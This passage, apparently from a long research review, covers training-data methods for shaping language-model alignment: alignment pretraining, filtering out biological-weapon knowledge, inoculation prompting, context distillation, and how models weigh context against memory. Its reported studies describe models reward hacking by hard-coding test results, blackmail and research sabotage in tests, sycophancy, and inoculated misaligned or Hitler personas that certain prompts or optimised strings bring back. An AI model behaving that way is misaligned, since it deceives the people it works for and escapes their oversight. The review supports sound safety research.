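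The evidence that ordinary web text makes models misaligned is weaker. A model that guessed would choose the misaligned option half the time, so the 45% and 51% results are close to chance. The bad examples had a clearer effect when the researchers added them at the very end of base-model training. The model chose the misaligned option on 74% of article questions and 68% of textbook questions, too often to be explained by guessing.

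### Comparing the documents with a system prompt

All four models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of fine-tuning and DPO. The researchers tested them again on the article questions, with and without a system prompt.

| System prompt | Ordinary data | AI discussion removed | Aligned documents added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9% | 30.8% | 13.2% |
| "You are an AI assistant." | 41.0% | 31.4% | 12.4% |
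| "You are a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant." | 33.5% | 27.7% | 9.3% |

The aligned documents and the longer prompt together lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 25.6 points, from 34.9% to 9.3%. The documents alone lowered it by 21.7 points. The prompt alone, used with the model trained on ordinary data, lowered it by 1.4 points, which is less than the uncertainty in the measurements. The other 2.5 points appeared only when the two were combined. The documents therefore contributed 85% of the improvement if they are added first, and 95% if the prompt is added first.

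The longer prompt appears to have little effect partly because its two parts work against each other. Telling the model trained on ordinary data that it was an AI assistant raised its misaligned choices by 6 points, and also asking it to be helpful, honest and harmless lowered them by 7.5. The words "AI assistant" barely affected the model trained without AI discussion. The pattern was the same on the textbook questions, where misaligned choices rose by 9.6 points with ordinary data and 1.1 with filtered data. This is probably the study's best evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment, because calling the model an AI assistant noticeably increased misalignment only when it had learned from ordinary discussion of AI.

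The same "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt had a much larger effect on Llama 2 7B, lowering its misaligned choices from 44.1% to 18.8%. That drop is almost as large as the one the documents and prompt produced together in the main experiment. The 85% to 95% share comes from one set of small models and one short prompt, so it isn't a general estimate of how curation compares with prompting.

The post-training probably also made the documents look more important. Its safety examples mainly taught the models to refuse toxic or dangerous requests, so it added little to what the documents taught about deception, power-seeking and the similar behaviour covered by the test. Olmo 3 7B, which had more training but none of these documents, chose the misaligned option only 15.2% of the time without a system prompt. More extensive ordinary training can evidently achieve nearly the same result without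 the documents.

The similarity between the documents and the test matters too. The researchers generated about 2,800 documents about aligned AIs for each article question. The good results on textbook questions show that the trained model had not just memorised scenarios, but both sets of questions came from one model and covered the same field. General fiction with good AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, worked much less well than the targeted documents.

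Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well through a long task, which models of this size can't do reliably. The researchers trained only one model per condition, and each cost about $35,000. Adding aligned documents throughout training lowered the average score on seven tests of ability from 49% to 45%, but the drop was only 2 points when they added the documents late.

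Misalignment rates stayed about the same after the team fine-tuned the models on another 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions, so the improvement survived this further training. But the aligned documents did not prevent emergent misalignment.

### After reinforcement learning

OpenAI tested the same documents on a stronger model, similar to its reasoning model o4-mini. It made three versions, one with 340 million added tokens of aligned documents, one with the same amount of misaligned documents, and one with neither. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

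On the original two-option questions, the versions still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic chat tests, aligned and misaligned documents usually gave similar results, and both did at least as well as adding no documents. On one test of concern for human well-being, the misaligned documents worked better. In tests where the models acted as agents, the average scores of the three versions did not differ significantly.

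OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make the subject of alignment more prominent in the model, so that it learns good behaviour more easily later. If so, stories about bad AIs could sometimes help. Results from the small models in *Alignment Pretraining* give some support for this. After post-training, the model that had seen misaligned documents throughout pretraining chose misaligned options 26.9% of the time, compared with 34.9% for the model trained on ordinary data. But adding the same kind of documents only near the end raised the rate to about 45%.

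Anthropic's documents about Claude's constitution, by contrast, kept their benefit through reinforcement learning. But Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning that trained the model to avoid harm, which reinforced what the documents taught, while OpenAI's reinforcement learning had nothing to do with alignment. Anthropic's documents also described the character it wanted Claude to have, rather than unrelated fictional AIs as OpenAI's did. The studies agree on blackmail, since Anthropic found less of it and it was the only chat test where OpenAI's aligned documents clearly beat the misaligned ones.

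Kutasov and colleagues think that a model falls back on habits from pretraining when safety training hasn't covered a situation. In a fictional test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The effect of its safety training seems to have depended partly on the name.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of how easily later training overrides such documents. The researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. The AI can follow a charter, which shares work fairly among qualified crews, or choose the cheapest crew. They midtrained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about AIs that follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to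 the same choice.

When the two motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. That fell to 13% when the researchers repeated the fine-tuning but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that chose the cheaper crew over the charter's choice. A similar change in the other direction halved a profit-seeking model's preference for the cheapest crew, from 92% to 46%.

The 2% figure makes the documents look weaker than they are. The other 98% of the fine-tuning examples fitted both motives equally well, so only the 164 conflicting ones distinguished between them, and all 164 supported the same motive. Even so, a developer could easily include that many bad examples by accident, and talking to the model might not reveal the problem. In conversation, the charter-trained models endorsed the charter about equally often whether or not their fine-tuning data included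 conflicting examples.

The documents helped less with rules that the fine-tuning examples didn't show. When Baines and colleagues used fine-tuning examples of only five of the charter's seven clauses, the documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter one. The effect shrank further when the documents described those two clauses without giving examples of them.

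Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In a separate 26-billion-parameter model, the documents increased charter-following by 34% after ordinary fine-tuning but by only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the researchers allowed the model to reason, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then still chose the cheaper crew. Reinforcement learning had reduced the charter's influence on the model's decisions even though the model had learned what the charter said.

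These experiments used an artificial task, and most had one training run per condition. Li and colleagues found a more lasting benefit in tests of harmful behaviour by AI agents. They trained models on 41 million tokens of documents explaining the values the models were meant to have, then fine-tuned them on between 1,250 and 80,000 examples. The documents improved the results at every amount of fine-tuning. The benefit probably lasted longer because the fine-tuning examples supported the documents, whereas those used by Baines and colleagues conflicted with them.

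### Removing dangerous knowledge

The case for filtering is stronger when the aim is to stop a model from learning something. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological weapons, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They evaluated the models with a public test of related but less dangerous knowledge.

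The filter first searched each document for terms from a list. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed without further checks. The strictest version of the filter deleted all the rest. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged midtraining documents and restored those it classified as safe, which nearly halved the share removed. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

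The filtered models did much worse on the test of dangerous knowledge, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. More importantly, they resisted relearning that knowledge during up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safety methods applied after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Developers of open-weight models particularly need this protection, because anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them.

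O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use harmful information when it appeared in their context, for example through a search tool, and that this restored much of the danger. A method called circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text, gave some protection. None of the defences stopped an attacker who combined fine-tuning with retrieved information. Filtering therefore helps most against people who can't find the dangerous information themselves.

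A broad filter also discards a lot of useful text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of the harmful documents, but only 44% of what it removed was harmful. It deleted more than 8% of the training data, including roughly one in 22 harmless documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that unwanted passages often appear inside otherwise harmless documents, and proposes filtering individual tokens instead.

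Another approach keeps the harmful text but directs what the model learns from it into a chosen set of weights, which the developer can later remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* reports that such methods can work even when the developer has identified only half of the harmful examples. An ordinary filter would leave the other half in the training data.

### When to add safety data

A model that knows less about harm won't necessarily refuse harmful requests. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared filtering with rewriting. They used a model to rewrite harmful web pages to keep useful facts but explain the dangers. They turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant declined a request and explained why. In some versions, they also marked harmful text with a special tag.

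Each model had 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. One received the rewritten material from the start, others received it after 20% or 60% of training, and one received only safe web text. With ordinary text generation, the base models that began receiving the rewritten material at 20% or 60% were the least likely to continue harmful prompts, and the model trained only on safe text was the most likely.

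This is compatible with O'Brien and colleagues' results, because the studies measured different things. Removing a subject can prevent a model from learning specific facts, but it doesn't teach the model how to respond to harmful requests. The rewritten documents did both to some extent, by explaining why the harmful act was wrong and giving examples of a refusal.

Starting in the middle of training also gave the safest models after instruction tuning. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, starting at 0% or 20% gave the best results, so 20% was the only starting point that did well at all three stages. Starting at 0% worked best with a generation method that used the tags to avoid harmful continuations, and it also led to fewer refusals of harmless requests.

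In Sam and colleagues' experiment, models that started training on safety data later also trained on less of it. This makes the good results from later starts more surprising, but it also means the experiment can't isolate the effect of timing. Average scores on tests of ability ranged only from 35.6% to 37.2%, and the highest score came from including safety data from the beginning.

*Alignment Pretraining* also suggests that developers don't need to add such documents from the start. When the researchers added aligned documents only in a final stage of base-model training, the model chose the misaligned option on 0.9% of article questions before post-training. After post-training without a system prompt, the rate was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% for the model that received the documents throughout. Adding the documents late took about a tenth as much synthetic text, and a developer could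 do this with an existing base model without repeating the rest of pretraining.

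## Prompts attached to training data

A fine-tuning example pairs a prompt with an answer, and changing the prompt can change what a model learns from the same answer. In the insecure-code experiments, training on the same flawed answers did far less harm when users had asked for them. In October 2025, two teams published a training method that uses this effect deliberately, and both called it inoculation prompting.

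### Asking for the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting is meant for data that teaches something useful together with something unwanted. It works like this:

1. The developer writes an instruction that requests the unwanted trait.
2. The developer adds the instruction to the training prompts and leaves the answers unchanged.
3. The model trains on these examples in the usual way.
4. The developer leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

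Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on correct answers to school mathematics problems, all written in both Spanish and capital letters. Without an added instruction in the training prompts, the model picked up both habits. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered unrelated requests in English, but often still in capitals. When the prompts instead included an instruction to capitalise, it answered in Spanish without capitals.

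This is probably because training changes a model less when the model already gives the correct answer a high probability. Each training step pushes up the model's score for the correct token by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. If the model gives a Spanish opening word a 1% chance, the push is 0.99. If the instruction has already raised that chance to 98%, the push is only 0.02, so training adds little to the model's tendency to speak Spanish. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so the push towards them stays strong.

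To test this explanation, Tan and colleagues first trained a small Qwen model to speak Spanish whenever the system prompt was "You are Bob." That prompt then worked about as well for inoculation as a direct request for Spanish. A similar association between the name Alice and capital letters had a weaker effect.

They also tried the method against emergent misalignment, using the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The training data included insecure code, examples of reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading) and odd artistic tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. In all three cases, the instruction nearly eliminated misaligned answers to ordinary questions, although the models still wrote insecure code. "You are malicious" worked almost perfectly, but "You are evil" was much less effective.

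The benefit of inoculation prompting seems to add to that of earlier training documents. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* compared two 6.9-billion-parameter models made with alignment pretraining with an ordinary one. A strong inoculation prompt lowered emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2% or 0.3% in all three.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in the other *Inoculation Prompting* paper, focused on whether models still learn the useful part of the data. In one experiment, they trained a small Qwen base model only on coding solutions that cheated, passing the one test shown in the prompt by hard-coding its result. Adding an instruction to write code that worked only on that test made the trained model cheat less and solve more problems properly. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model did better than before training, probably because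 the examples still taught it Python syntax and how to follow a request. Irrelevant instructions, such as not to use C#, worked much less well.

The method also reduced toxicity in replies to Reddit posts, reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, and sycophancy about mathematics. But it could be sensitive to small changes in wording. In the sycophancy experiment, the prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it far less effective.

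### A simple model of the effect

Wichers and colleagues describe the method with a short formula:

T₁ = T₀ + k(T* − Tₛ)

T₀ is how often the untrained model shows a trait under an ordinary prompt, and Tₛ is how often it does so with the instruction. T* is how often the trait appears in the training answers, and T₁ is how often the trained model shows it without the instruction. Training includes the instruction, so the model starts at Tₛ and moves to T*. The constant k is the share of that change that carries over to ordinary prompts.

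Suppose a developer wants a model to be friendly and plans to train it on a set of tutoring answers. Of these answers, 80% are friendly, but 90% agree with students' mistakes. Before training, the model is friendly 40% of the time and agrees with 10% of mistakes.

| Instruction during training | k | Agreement, untrained model with instruction | Agreement after training | Friendliness, untrained model with instruction | Friendliness after training |
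|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10% | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| "Try to agree with the student." | 1 | 70% | 30% | 40% | 80% |
| "Always say the student is right." | 1 | 90% | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| "Always say the student is right." | 0.5 | 90% | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| "Act like the student's biggest fan." | 1 | 90% | 10% | 70% | 50% |

The second instruction prevents the unwanted trait completely because it already produces as much agreement as the training answers contain. If k is only 0.5, the model also learns half as much friendliness as it should. The "biggest fan" instruction makes the untrained model friendlier too, so the model has less friendliness left to learn from training.

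Wichers and colleagues saw the same problem in GPT-4.1 mini. The model kept almost all the playfulness when they trained it on playful, brief answers and inoculated against brevity. But when they trained it on empathetic, playful answers and inoculated against playfulness, it also failed to learn empathy, because playful answers tend to be empathetic. Across 32 comparisons, k was consistently close to 1, and slightly lower for large effects.

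The formula lets developers choose an instruction using little compute. They can try several on the untrained model and keep the one that brings out the unwanted trait most strongly. In four tests, the correlation between how strongly an instruction brought out the trait and how well it worked as an inoculation was between 0.57 and 0.90.

The experiment with hard-coded solutions fits the formula less well. None of the instructions made the untrained Qwen base model cheat, so Tₛ was no higher than T₀. With k near 1, the formula predicts that inoculation would have no effect, but it worked. k may instead have been low for cheating, which would mean that the model learned during training to cheat mainly when the instruction was present.

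### The effect of any fixed prompt

A model that can learn to tie a behaviour to an instruction might also tie that behaviour to any text that appears in every training prompt. Riché and Warncke tested this in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026) by repeating seven earlier experiments. In some, they replaced the inoculation prompt with an irrelevant one, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus.

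Irrelevant prompts weakened some traits in most of the setups, but not in the experiment with Spanish and capital letters. Occasionally they weakened traits as much as real inoculation prompts did. Real inoculation prompts often weakened the wanted trait as well as the unwanted one. Training on thousands of paraphrases of the instruction, instead of one fixed wording, restored much of the wanted trait but usually brought back some of the unwanted one.

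Some of the published effect therefore comes from removing a familiar prompt at test time, regardless of the prompt's content. Riché and Warncke couldn't determine how much, and they had only one training run per condition. They still think the meaning of the instruction accounts for most of the effect when the method succeeds.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, found a better remedy than paraphrasing. Ordinary inoculation never shows the model how to behave when the prompt doesn't request the unwanted trait, so they gave varied, ordinary prompts to the 5% of examples that contained only the wanted trait. They repeated these examples until they made up a quarter of training, and kept the inoculation prompt on the rest.

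Across six setups, this reduced the unwanted trait and preserved more of the wanted one than inoculating everything. Repeating the same clean examples with the inoculation prompt attached helped less, so the gain came partly from the prompts. The developer doesn't have to sort the data perfectly. Inoculating clean examples by mistake had little effect, but mistaking bad examples for clean ones made the unwanted trait noticeably more common.

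### Prompts that bring the trait back

Inoculation leaves the unwanted behaviour in the model, and other prompts can trigger it. Tan and colleagues inoculated a model while training it on insecure code, and found that it gave some misaligned answers when prompted with "You write secure code".

Dubiński and colleagues found more such prompts for a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." An especially effective one closely matched the instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's posts about Hitler. These prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code, so a prompt's effect can depend heavily on earlier training.

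In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that taught it to answer as Hitler when a question used a particular format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time in that format. When they inoculated the training data with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", the persona almost disappeared in most training runs when there was no system prompt. Putting the inoculation prompt back raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even the system prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and only very similar wording could bring the persona back, so results from one prompt may not hold for another.

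Newer models have the same weakness. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) tested Qwen3.6, Gemma 4 and OLMo 3.1 models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, using the improved method of Dymkiewicz and colleagues. In the cases where the test was informative, 12% to 32% of answers were misaligned when a user typed the inoculation prompt.

Africa and Holmes tried to solve this with an instruction that users can't type. They added a new token to the model's vocabulary and trained only that token, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the unwanted trait. They used the token as the inoculation prompt and deleted it before deployment. This lowered the rate of the trait under the typed English prompt to at most 8%, but the method failed for sycophancy and harassment. The behaviour also remained in the weights, and on Gemma, an attacker with access to them could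 find strings of text that brought it back almost as strongly as before.

Moving inoculation to midtraining doesn't remove the problem either. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which also uses a special token, adding a cue such as "quarantine" to the system prompt raised misalignment from 0.21 to as much as 0.51.

A developer also has to know about the unwanted trait before training, and the model has to be able to show it when prompted. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested three cases where no prompt could produce the trait: writing in a new cipher, hate speech from a model trained to refuse it, and sycophancy in a base model that didn't reliably follow instructions. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods, as the formula predicts when Tₛ is close to T₀. The team did better by training a small set of extra weights to produce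 the trait, attaching them during fine-tuning and then removing them.

Suppressing a trait may not be enough to produce the desired behaviour. A tutor that stops agreeing with mistakes still has to correct them, but *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely corrected mistakes on a mathematics test designed to rule out shortcuts.

### Reward hacking at Anthropic

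The best-known practical use is in reinforcement learning, where a model can discover reward hacks by itself. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also became misaligned in other ways. Ordinary safety training on chats made the models behave well in chats, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained in some tests where they acted as agents.

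Telling the model during reinforcement learning that reward hacking was acceptable reduced the broader misalignment by 75% to 90%, though the instruction wasn't mainly meant to stop the cheating itself. MacDiarmid and colleagues think a model learns in pretraining to associate cheating with bad characters, and that permission to cheat breaks this association. Similarly, an employee who looks for loopholes because the boss asked for a security test isn't being dishonest.

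Anthropic has since used inoculation prompting in some high-risk parts of training for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Africa and Holmes. In reinforcement learning, unlike in fine-tuning on fixed examples, the instruction can encourage the model to try more hacks and so get better at them.

Dubiński and colleagues point out that the 75% to 90% figure comes from tests without the inoculation prompt, so it doesn't rule out misbehaviour that a similar prompt could bring back. But they also found reasons why reinforcement learning might leave less of it. During reinforcement learning, a model trains on answers it wrote itself under the instruction, and it often reasons before answering. They imitated each condition separately by fine-tuning models to give false answers to trivia questions:

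| Model | Training answers | Misaligned answers when the inoculation prompt returns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Written by another model | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Written by GPT-4.1 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written by another model, without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written by another model, with reasoning | 3.1% |

Both changes helped, though Qwen3-32B did not benefit from training on its own answers. The reasoning may work as a longer inoculation prompt, since the model often explains in it that the user wants a wrong answer. MacDiarmid and colleagues' results also suggest that the source of the answers matters. When they took finished attempts, added permission to hack and fine-tuned a model on them, the model still became misaligned.

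Alex Mallen, one of Wichers's co-authors, noted that giving a model general permission to hack worked in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, while fine-tuning on fixed examples required quite specific instructions. If this holds up, it is an important advantage for reinforcement learning, because developers rarely know in advance which hack a model will find.

Other tests of inoculation in reinforcement learning gave mixed results on how well it stops the hacking itself. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models cheated on nearly every attempt during training but almost never once the instruction was removed. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found that inoculation suppressed hacking "only partially and inconsistently", with average rates between 23% and 45% in four test conditions. Training documents don't seem to replace the prompt, since fine-tuning on synthetic documents did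 not inoculate models against misalignment from reward hacking in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026).

### Moving a prompt into the weights

Context distillation uses a prompt for the opposite purpose, to make a model keep a behaviour after the prompt has gone. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes the basic version, in which one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher answers a set of requests with the prompt in its context. The student then trains on the same requests and answers without the prompt. In symbols, training minimises the average over requests x of

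KL( p(y | c, x; θ₀) ‖ p(y | x; θ) )

where c is the prompt, y the answer, θ₀ the original weights and θ the weights in training. At zero, the new model would answer without the prompt exactly as the old one did with it.

The two methods differ in when the prompt is present:

| Method | Prompt while the answers are written | Prompt during training | Behaviour under an ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
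| Context distillation | Present | Absent | Becomes more common |
| Inoculation on existing examples | Usually absent | Present | Learned less |
| Inoculation in reinforcement learning | Present | Present | Learned less |

Kutasov and colleagues used a form of context distillation to teach Claude to explain its ethical reasons. The main benefit for a company running a service is that the model no longer has to process the prompt. With a 2,000-token system prompt and a million requests a day, the service would otherwise process two billion extra tokens daily, although storing intermediate results can save some of that work. The prompt also takes up no room in the context, and a user can't override the trained behaviour just by asking the model to ignore the system prompt.

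The student model learns what the teacher did, which may differ from what the teacher was prompted to do. When Riché and Warncke asked a model for playful answers in French, only about three quarters of the answers were in French, so a student trained on them would learn to answer in French only some of the time. The student may also never learn a prompt's instructions for handling refunds if none of the training requests mention refunds.

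A student model can also learn a preference that nobody sees in the teacher's answers. Tan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write about 30,000 lists of random numbers. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the lists without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the fine-tuned model said "owl" 25% of the time, up from 10%. Mentioning owls in the training prompts prevented this, even when the prompts told the model to hate them. A developer who generates data under a system prompt and then deletes the prompt may therefore pass on more of the prompt's influence than a reader of the data would notice.

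*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) instead has the student write the answers, without the prompt. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards those that a teacher with the prompt would give for the same text, so it corrects the kinds of answer the student actually writes.

A distilled prompt is harder to change than a written one. Each new context needs its own round of training, which is too slow for interactive use (*Encode Once, Answer Many*, 2026). To remove a bad line of the prompt after distillation, a company would have to retrain the model or restore old weights.

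*When Context Returns* (2026) found that a model trained to absorb a prompt could do worse with the prompt put back than without it, because it had only learned to answer when the prompt was absent. A company could easily cause this problem by leaving its old system prompt in place after an update. In the paper, training the model to give stable answers with or without the prompt narrowed the gap.

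## Information in the prompt against information in the weights

Distilling a prompt into the weights changes where the information is stored, which affects how well the model uses it. Some researchers have studied this by giving models context that contradicts what they learned in training. Others have put the same new information in either the prompt or the weights and tested what the model could do with it.

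### Measuring a conflict

Argentina held the men's football World Cup from 2022 until Spain won the 2026 final, so a model trained before that final will name the wrong champions unless its context includes the new result. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) uses this example to explain why a model should usually rely on its context. But a model should also resist false information that an attacker has inserted into a prompt.

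Their tests use a blunter contradiction, which they took from a 2023 study by Yu and colleagues. The prompt states that the capital of Poland is London, then asks for the capital of Poland. One way to score the result is to compare two log-probabilities:

m = log P(London | prompt) − log P(Warsaw | prompt)

If London has a probability of 0.6 and Warsaw 0.2, m is ln(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1, and the model follows the context. If m is negative, the model favours the answer it learned in training. Letting the model write a few words and checking which city it names gives similar results.

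*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) points out that early studies disagreed about whether models usually rely on information in the prompt or in their weights. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues found that models tended to stick to what they had learned, especially about familiar names. Jian Xie and colleagues found in 2023 that models often changed their answers when the prompt gave coherent and convincing evidence against them.

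### Size and familiarity

Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models of up to 32 billion parameters on 47,299 false statements about capitals, and on smaller sets about books, companies, athletes and official languages. Larger models kept to their trained answers more often (rank correlation 0.53).

Part of this correlation arises because the small models had not learned some of the facts tested. Even when the prompt contained no conflicting information, GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models could not say who wrote any book in the test, so there was no correct answer for a false one to override. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters could give most of the capitals and official languages. The correlations for those two subjects were 0.48 and 0.43, compared with about 0.8 for the other four. Size still seems to matter when a model has learned the answer, but less than the results for the other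 four subjects suggest.

Of the 31 models, 17 were clearly more likely to give the answer learned in training, rather than the one in the prompt, when the question was about a frequently mentioned country. Qwen3-32B, the largest model, showed no such pattern. Even obscure capitals may have appeared often enough in its 36 trillion training tokens for it to learn them thoroughly. The estimates of how familiar each country was may also not match Qwen's training data, because they came from general word frequencies.

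Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five widely used assistants on 450 questions, mostly about films and other creative works. In one version, a false sentence came just before the question. In another, the model answered first and was then shown the false sentence as a new source that disagreed. In a third version, with 100 questions, the prompt told the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer. "Obscure" and "famous" are the bottom and top thirds of the questions by Wikipedia page views.

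| Model | False sentence first, obscure | False sentence first, famous | Model answers first, obscure | Model answers first, famous | Told to use own knowledge, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
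| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

Once Claude had given its own answer, each tenfold increase in page views lowered the log-odds of it switching to the false answer by about 0.9. This fits the formula Bigelow and colleagues used for personas, if the trained fact is treated as the starting inclination and the false sentence as evidence against it.

The table overstates how readily the models give up correct answers. Without a document, they answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so the false sentence often replaced an answer that was already wrong. In a related test, Llama accepted the false sentence 83% of the time when its own answer had been wrong and 57% when it had been right. DeepSeek's rates when it answered first are low partly because it hedged, giving neither answer about a quarter of the time.

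### Instructions and plausibility

Instructions had the largest effect in Jeripity Venkata's tests. All five models gave the false answer essentially every time when told to use only the document, but three of them gave it less than 12% of the time when told to use their own knowledge. The second instruction also warned about errors, which may explain part of the difference.

The same kind of instruction worked much less well in Sun and colleagues' experiments. They found questions that a model answered consistently, then gave it passages that agreed with its answer or contradicted it plausibly or absurdly. For example, a model might answer that a boulder carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos. A plausible contradiction would be that Mars's gravity made them, and an absurd one that a dance party did. When told to rely on its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 gave its original answer 89.2% of the time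 with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an absurd one and 33.7% with a plausible one.

The quality of the evidence probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Jeripity Venkata used single sentences with randomly chosen names, which made some of the claims impossible. One named an Assyrian king as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Sun and colleagues took their plausible passages from datasets of questions with more than one acceptable answer. GPT-5.2 disobeyed its instructions when it changed its answer, but the change may have been justified.

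Models also did not reliably follow instructions to use only the passage. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage was absurd than when it agreed with the model's answer. Such conflict made little difference when the task was just to copy out a sentence. Repeating a passage several times made models rely on it more, often as much as adding an explanation of why it was right.

The same conflict can affect an LLM judge. Sun and colleagues describe a passage that said toothache could be treated at home with remedies including motor oil. The correct answer according to the passage was "yes". A model answered "yes" and repeated the remedies, but GPT-4o, acting as the judge, marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 graded answers, GPT-4o's agreement with a human grader was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.90 between two human graders.

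### Authority and wording

How a prompt presents a claim can matter as much as the claim itself. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B answered "purple" 90% of the time when told that grass is "definitely purple" and 14% of the time when told that this was an unverified rumour, a difference of 4.0 in log-odds. Replacing "I might be wrong" with "I am certain" changed the rate by only about one percentage point.

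To find out how the models used this information, they measured the average difference in activations between high-authority and low-authority prompts, using only true claims. They then swapped that component between matched prompts that made false claims. The swap closed 68% of the gap in behaviour in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, while random swaps did almost nothing. If this component explained the whole effect, swapping it would have reversed the gap, so it explains only part of the effect.

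The effect of authority is also fragile. In questions about countries and US states, authority changed behaviour by 45 to 49 points. Adding redundant statements to the prompt reduced this effect to between 7 and 12 points, even though the facts and the possible answers stayed the same.

Fouilhé and colleagues found similar instability. Changing only the form of the question, for example from a plain question to "Of course, the capital of Poland is", changed the rate at which Qwen3-14B gave the trained answer by 95 percentage points. A coherent passage supporting the false claim made every model more likely to accept it, with a median rise of 19 points. But in Pythia-2.8B, 128 tokens of irrelevant text about plant cells had a comparable effect, raising the acceptance rate from 29% to 93%. In newer models, this kind of text lowered the rate by up to 39 points.

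Post-training had no consistent effect either. It made Qwen3 models give the trained answer 13 points less often on average, but made the Instruct versions of Ministral-3 give it 21 points more often. The result from a single prompt is therefore weak evidence of whether a model generally follows its context. However, *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026), which covered 27 kinds of fact, found that it is easier to make a model copy from its context than recall an answer from its weights.

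### The same new facts in both places

Conflict tests can't show which is the better place for a new fact, because pretraining may have repeated the old fact thousands of times while the prompt states the new one once. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, removed this advantage by inventing the facts. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the documents in its context, then asked about things the documents implied but did not state:

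- **Reversals.** After reading that "femp are more dangerous than glon", the model had to judge whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp.
- **Syllogisms.** From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", it had to conclude that all troff are yomp.
- **Fictional celebrities.** The documents gave a name and then a description, such as the director of an invented film. The test gave the description and asked for the name.
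- **A larger body of knowledge.** The team took 110 real categories of animals and objects, with their properties, and replaced the words with nonsense.

The model answered almost every question about the celebrities correctly when the documents were in its context, but almost none after fine-tuning. Guessing among the four names would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model scored lower because it tended to choose names that had come after a description in training, whatever the question. Its score therefore reflects this bias as well as a failure to reverse the facts.

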